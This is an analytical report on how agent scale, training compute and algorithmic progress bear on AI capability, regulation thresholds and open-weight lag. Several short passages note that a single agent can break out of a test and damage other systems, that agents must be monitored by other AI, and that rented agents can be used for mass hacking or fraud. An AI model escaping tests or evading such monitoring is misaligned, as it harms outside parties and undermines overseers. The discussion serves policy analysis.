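Half a million agents don't finish a project half a million times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, and n agents split the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If s is 5%, a hundred agents finish about 17 times faster than one agent. Ten thousand agents finish almost 20 times faster, and adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 20.

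The same thing happens on a small scale in *AgentR*, a system that scores research papers. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) reports an opening stage of 28 seconds, followed by about 25 seconds per paper. With five papers, five parallel workers cut the estimated time from 155 seconds to 53, so the job runs 2.9 times as fast rather than five times.

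Some parts of AI research have to happen in order, including waiting for a training run to finish and often for a person. The investor Tunguz, summarising figures from OpenAI, writes that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute bought only three times the work-hours. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

### The cost of coordination

Agents that work together also have to keep track of one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and total compute the same. The best result for teams was an 80.8% improvement over a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70%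 worse than a single agent. Using a team also tended to reduce performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task.

When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, the team amplified errors 17.2-fold. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted picks the best team structure for 87% of the cases they held back but explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how well a team will perform.

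Teams and lone agents had the same total compute, so each team member had less than a lone agent did. That is a fair test for someone with a fixed amount of compute, but a lab with spare chips can give every team member as much as the lone agent had, so its losses from using teams might be smaller.

Other experiments on team size had similar results. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent that has all the information with teams whose members have to share it with each other. Teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and on the harder tasks teams of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse. This is close to a worst case, since people mostly use teams for jobs that are too large for one agent. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 raised the total number of completed tasks for most models, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's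 Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Organising the agents well recovers some of the loss. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a defined responsibility, reviews its work and passes finished parts to the agents that need them. Across three models, the system raised the pass rate on long coding tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points over baseline agents. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well a model can direct other agents, attributes success more to avoiding needless waiting and repeated work than to the number of agents running at once.

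### Answers that are hard to check

Agents making separate attempts at the same problem hardly need to coordinate, though somebody still has to work out which attempt succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to include one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts, using a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.44%. The gains were much smaller when the final answer was chosen by a vote among the attempts or by a second model. The largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems, with 100 times the compute.

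*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the gap. Voting returns the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, adding votes only makes it more likely to be returned. An imperfect checker has a similar problem, because more attempts also produce more wrong answers that it accepts.

Asking a model to check its work repeatedly helps up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had models judge mathematical proofs up to 64 times each, allowing them to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. One model caught 41.4% of wrong proofs with 16 judgments and 39.7% with 64. Repeated judgments by the same model tend to miss the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this overlap when dividing compute between making attempts and checking them. It also cites an earlier fit in which ten times the compute should go to about 3.7 times as many attempts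 and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

A large stock of compute is therefore most useful for problems with a quick and reliable test. Computer code often has one, as do mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check. OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the attempts were difficult to verify without expert review.

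### What large teams have done

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 2026 project in which Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. In two weeks, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system. The work cost just under $20,000 at public prices.

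The agents coordinated by leaving files that marked which task each had taken. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But the Linux kernel was a single enormous task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, an example of how Amdahl's law limits parallel work. Carlini divided the work himself by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

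The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Reading also takes arithmetic unless the chips can reuse stored results, so the earlier figure of 500,000 agents is an upper limit even before accounting for memory. On the other hand, if all 16 agents ran throughout, each wrote only about 7 tokens per second, probably because they spent much of their time running tests. Waiting agents use no arithmetic, but they take up memory unless the operator moves their context elsewhere.

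OpenAI's project was far larger. In September 2026, its agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The group's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

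If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, so the 50 assumed earlier is realistic. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, but if it matched the hypothetical model above, writing those tokens took about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The agents' work therefore probably took far less compute than training the model they ran on.

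The result also shows that thousands of agents can coordinate successfully, even though teams of 50 did poorly in *Silo-Bench*. OpenAI split the agents into groups that tried different versions of the problem, and used its coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful findings between groups. But OpenAI didn't compare this with a smaller team, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 10,000 agents it needed. Nearly 100 agents had already taken about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

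### What a customer can rent

A rich customer could have afforded a project of this size. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) contrasts the run with the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If the agents on the Euler problem wrote at the same rate, their tokens would cost about $37,000.

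Customers could not buy the model OpenAI used, an internal one that it describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI switched to a further-trained version partway through. It could also start within days of hearing a rumour, and move agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The cost of the Euler result suggests that early access to a better model mattered more than the number of agents, at least for that problem.

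Customers can already rent large agent teams, as Carlini's budget shows. They can also rent chips and run an open-weight model, with no model provider watching what the agents do. Renting enough compute to train a frontier model is much harder, because training takes a huge, tightly connected cluster for weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic train on clusters they don't own, but few companies can sign contracts of that size.

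Prices could widen or narrow the gap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, many more people could soon afford projects that are expensive today. But Epoch AI also expects a shortage of compute, especially for agents that keep a lot of text in context, to raise the price of frontier capabilities while everyday users move to smaller models. OpenAI itself warns in *The Participation Economy* that large institutions could extend their advantages if they alone can afford the most capable agents.

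### Which harms depend on scale

Some harms need very little compute once a dangerous model exists. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one conversation, and a single agent can break out of a test and damage another company's systems. The risk of these harms depends on how capable the model is and who can use it. A lab's large cluster is relevant because it produced the model, but running another 100,000 agents would not make any one harmful answer more dangerous.

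Other harms grow with the number of agents. An attacker could search thousands of software systems for weaknesses at once, or run a fraud with a separate conversation for each victim. Large numbers of agents are especially useful for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. A customer could rent enough agents for some of this, though the provider might notice and cut off access. A lab running its own models has no outside model provider that could do this, even if it rents the chips.

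The harm most specific to large labs would come from agents speeding up AI research itself, since a lab can combine an unreleased model with huge numbers of agents and the compute to test their ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argues that the methods behind recent mathematical results should work for anything that people can test definitively, including improvements to AI. His argument is plausible for small experiments with a clear score, but less convincing for research that depends on large training runs or on judging which questions are worth asking, where Amdahl's law limits the speedup and ideas are hard to test.

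Scale also makes agents harder to supervise. The 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes project are roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read. Labs therefore have to use AI to monitor AI. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot with the type of work. At that rate, a lab running 500,000 agents would need the compute of another 100,000 to monitor them.

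## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Lawmakers who use compute to identify risky models usually count only the operations used in training. Heim and Koessler defend this practice by linking compute to loss (a model's prediction error), loss to capability, and capability to risk. Compute and loss are very strongly linked, but the link between loss and capability is much looser, as figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show.

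### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

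Loss falls as a power law as developers increase model size, data and compute, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. In their 2020 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to compute^−0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study fitted a formula with a floor:

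loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No amount of compute removes the 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly.

A developer with 10^25 FLOP that splits its compute between parameters and tokens to minimise this loss would train a model with about 117 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.85. With 10^26 FLOP, it would train about 330 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens and reach about 1.80. The tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor, but only 2.5% of the total. The typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 15.8% to 16.5%.

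Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the Chinchilla data and got different constants, so these numbers are only illustrative. The general pattern is reliable enough for labs to plan very expensive training runs using results from much smaller ones.

### From loss to abilities

The rise in probability from 15.8% to 16.5% isn't enough to judge whether the larger model can hack into a bank, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a rare, dangerous skill may affect very few of the tokens.

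Long tasks make prediction even harder. Suppose one model completes each step of a 50-step task 90% of the time, and a better model completes each step 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the whole task rises from 0.5% to 61%. A tester who looks only at finished tasks would see a sudden jump in ability. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. They depend partly on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which can go up or down as compute grows.

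In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that researchers have only shown that scaling laws hold for pre-training loss, and that results on actual tasks are often unclear. Hooker notes that code generation is one exception, having improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models, and policymakers want to extrapolate much further than a lab does when planning its next training run.

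OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also can't predict which capabilities will come with lower loss. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's loss figures and proposed using them to compare developers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". If the person with the best data can't predict them, a legislator can't choose a FLOP threshold on the grounds that a particular danger begins there.

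### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Pre-training loss also leaves out any later training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its parameters to favour whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that loss doesn't measure it. Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

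Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index from nearly 40 benchmarks so that it could follow progress over long periods. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
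| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

(The losses are lower than in the Chinchilla example because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.)

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

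Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The figures mainly show that pre-training compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute, but less so for a law that counts every training stage, because it would include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

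GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less total training compute. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator ranking models by compute in 2025 would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch AI expected that with GPT-6, the more capable model would again be the one trained with more compute.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Training compute probably works similarly. A competent lab that uses 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to produce a weak model, but a lab that uses much less may still produce a strong one.

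### Better methods and better data

Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure this progress by working out how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one. If a 2019 method needs 4 × 10^19 FLOP to reach the score that a 2025 method reaches with 10^19, efficiency has improved fourfold.

Patel and Han (2026) ran this kind of test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses weren't comparable across different training data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model design improved it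 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so they multiply to a gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives an older, higher estimate. It used published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

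If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At a factor of 1.9, the same drop would take about three and a half years. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, even if the threshold was at the right level when lawmakers chose it.

Neither estimate measures what frontier labs achieve with their private methods. Patel and Han studied only pre-training, and their largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. They suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have capacity to spare. They also think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large runs possible, which tests on small models can't measure.

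Progress may have sped up recently. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster, at a rate of 0.156 a year. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

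gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly a catch-up that OpenAI can't repeat every year. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting change in the rate, and results from a few more models should show which is right.

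Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that take many operations to develop, because researchers have to train large models, from those that take few operations but many chips, such as better ways to split work across chips. A lab with a huge stock of chips may therefore be especially good at finding methods that let it train models with less compute. Its models would then use an unremarkable amount of training compute, even though the lab's total compute made them possible.

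### Anthropic's disclosure

This may describe Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 paper, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Progress could therefore accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

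McCandlish didn't give a total for any model, and the word "most" means the strongest ones could be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), suggesting that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. The same discussion cites a follow-up in which McCandlish says the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic didn't get under 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

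Outsiders' estimates of training compute don't seem to have been far off. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* put Claude Opus at around 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thinks the true figure could be about a quarter of that. An error of that size hardly matters when describing the general growth of AI, but it can change whether a model falls under a law with a 10^26 threshold.

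The disclosure also shows that we can infer little about a lab from the training total of a single model. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. A developer with 20,000 H100s would need less than five months, but it probably wouldn't know how to use those operations to produce a frontier model.

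backslashN, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a secret project might need fewer chips than negotiators had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on where the more dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods have since cut the requirement threefold, then matching it would still take 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is right: the disclosure sets a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, while an agreement would need to know the minimum for the dangerous ones.

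McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI research. The policy conclusion was that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, because a compute threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

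### Specialised biological models

Training compute is most clearly a poor predictor of capability when comparing models that do different jobs. The protein model AlphaFold 2, for example, took less than a thousandth of the compute that would have triggered the general rule in the revoked US order. The order therefore had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins.

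Hooker found problems with this biological threshold within a year. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, because only the much higher general threshold would then apply. Galactica-120B, for example, can work with biological sequences although its developers didn't train it primarily on them.

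The lower threshold might therefore catch harmless models and miss worrying ones. These examples date from 2024 and don't establish how dangerous today's biological models are. But they are a good reason to judge such models by their training data and tested abilities, since neither 10^23 nor 10^26 corresponds to a known level of biological danger.

### Can a rough filter still work?

Hooker concludes more broadly that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that risk depends on things other than capability. Two models that took the same number of operations to train can pose different risks if only one has had safety training, yet both would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it search and other tools, with little or no extra training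 compute.

Hooker also points to how quickly small models improve. The best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

The Falcon example is weaker than its 22-fold gap in parameters suggests, because training compute also depends on the number of tokens. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama. The example still counts against ranking models by FLOP, but less strongly.

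Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same argument to policymakers, and adds that regulators who focus on the largest models may neglect harms that smaller ones already cause. It draws heavily on Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm at the time, so it isn't independent support. Cohere also develops language models and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because an initial filter only has to put nearly all the dangerous models above the line and most of the others below it. It doesn't have to measure danger or rank the best models correctly. Hooker's leaderboard examples provide little evidence about whether a threshold can do this, since none of those models was near the frontier.

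Recent data can only partly test this reply. Epoch AI says it has little information about the compute used to train closed models, especially new ones, and that it tests fewer small models because it prioritizes frontier models. As a result, many of the strongest models have no compute figures and many of the weakest have no test scores, so any overall correlation is hard to trust.

The limited evidence suggests that training compute distinguishes models' capabilities well when the gap in compute is very large and poorly when it is small. Suppose one developer's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's. Its model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would match the rival's at 1.5 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the rival's model. But a developer with 10^23 FLOP would need methods a thousand times as efficient as a rival's to match a model trained with 10^26. Patel and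 Han found a 44-fold efficiency gain in six years. The main way to match the larger model without such efficient methods is to build on someone else's work, by adapting an open-weight model or by distillation.

The reply therefore holds for general-purpose models that different developers train from scratch at about the same time. Compute can separate frontier models from the thousands of small models that regulators have no reason to inspect. But Anthropic's disclosure shows that a filter set at 10^26 would have missed some frontier models, which the filter must catch.

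Unlike training compute, loss reflects better pre-training methods as well as more chips, which makes it a possible alternative marker of capability. However, labs measure it on different data, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would remove much of that difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think developers could game a limit on loss, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly but could be just as dangerous.

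## How long does a compute lead last, and does it leave overseers time to act?

Early oversight is useful only if other developers take long enough to match the leading labs' dangerous capabilities. A government could test a model, warn the people at risk and perhaps pass a law in two years, but not in two weeks.

### How leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this process. They write the performance of an AI model as

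performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first (the performance effect).

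Suppose a large lab, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and some dangerous capability requires a certain level of performance. At first none of them can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the lab reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the lab has developed newer capabilities that nobody else has.

A lab can therefore stay ahead forever and still have only a short lead in any particular capability. The short lead is usually what matters for safety. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs only a model good enough to do it, even if a better one exists. The lab's continuing lead helps the hospital only if someone uses the better model for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful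 about biology, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

In the simple version of the model, budgets stay constant, everyone gets the better methods at the same time, and people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is true. Large labs have raised their budgets faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, both of which lengthen their lead. Published model parameters and theft shorten it. Any ceiling on useful performance would also shorten it, because followers could catch up completely once the leader reached the ceiling.

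### A worked case

If followers get better methods as soon as the leader does, the lead in a particular capability depends on two numbers:

lead in years = ln(leader's training compute ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the compute required)

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a follower whose compute stays at 10^25 FLOP must wait for the requirement to fall tenfold. That takes ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years, if the requirement falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold a year. If the follower's compute also triples every year, the wait is only a little over a year even at the slower rate.

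A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is slightly faster than the historical estimates of 1.9 and 2.8 for algorithmic progress. Because these rates compound, doubling the pace of progress would turn a threefold yearly fall into a ninefold one, so a tenfold fall is less extreme than it sounds. If AI makes research on training methods twice as fast, and the results spread, compute leads could last half as long.

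The formula overestimates the leads of real companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much on compute as Z.ai, which the formula translates into a lead of 2.6 years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the tenfold rate. The measured leads are much shorter. This is partly because a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of its training runs, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. Followers also have ways to catch up that the formula leaves out.

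### How far behind are open-weight models?

The easiest lead to measure is that of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Researchers take an open model's score and look for the date when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task models can complete, and Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index. For hacking skills, there are tests by Epoch and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

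| What the test measures | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model, 3 December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
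| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Overseers may have less than three months to act, even if the lag is three months on a given day. The best open model on Raschka's list, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out. The shorter number is the better one for planning a response, since the capability became available to everyone on the day of release. Earlier releases varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

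The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. If so, the three-month figure may make open models look closer than they are. The hacking lag is more useful to an overseer than any general index because it concerns a capability that people worry about.

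It isn't clear whether the hacking lag is still shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its latest range is a clear improvement for open models. Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of that range, but it comes from different tests.

Open-weight release matters for safety because nobody can then take the model back or control who uses it, whereas a closed lab can at least block an account. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

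Running a large open model still takes several expensive chips, which delays access for some people. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. At roughly that point, the individual in Pilz and colleagues' example can use the capability at home.

### Distillation

A follower can catch up quickly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In the original form of the technique, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the "teacher" gives to every possible next token. This gives the student much more information than the correct answer alone would. A rival who can only buy access to the teacher usually sees its text but not all of its probabilities, though the text is often enough. The rival sends the teacher many thousands of problems, discards the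 answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

The cost is small compared with that of a frontier training run. Suppose a developer buys 10 billion tokens of worked solutions at about $50 per million, the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That costs $500,000. If the student has 100 billion active parameters, training on those tokens once takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

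This is less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. A developer with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for the full run but about four hours for this amount.

The follower still needs a good model to start from, because a weak student model can learn to imitate the style of an expert solution without being able to solve the next problem. Distillation works best for skills that a teacher model can demonstrate in text, such as solving mathematics problems or using a code editor. It saves the follower the enormous number of failed attempts needed to discover good solutions. But it doesn't supply the leader's methods, so a follower that relies on it will probably have trouble getting ahead.

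Other developers can't distil a model until the lab releases it, unless someone steals the parameters or leaks the outputs, so delaying a release also delays distillation. After release, the lab can hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic's abandoned policy of degrading suspected competitors' answers shows that such defences can also harm honest customers.

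Nobody outside the companies knows how many months distillation cuts from the lag. The public data can't separate its effect from those of copied methods, better chips or researchers who change employers. Distillation also makes training compute a weaker marker of a model's abilities, since the student model's training total leaves out most of the compute that produced them.

### How fast do capabilities grow?

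How much danger can build up during a lag depends on the pace of progress. METR tracks this pace through a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Researchers time people on each task, mostly in software, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

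*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That rate is about tenfold a year, so if the trend held, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month lag and 3.5 during a lag of six and a half months. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

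The length of the AI time horizon is much less certain than how fast it is growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that longer tasks are mostly harder for AI, but tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

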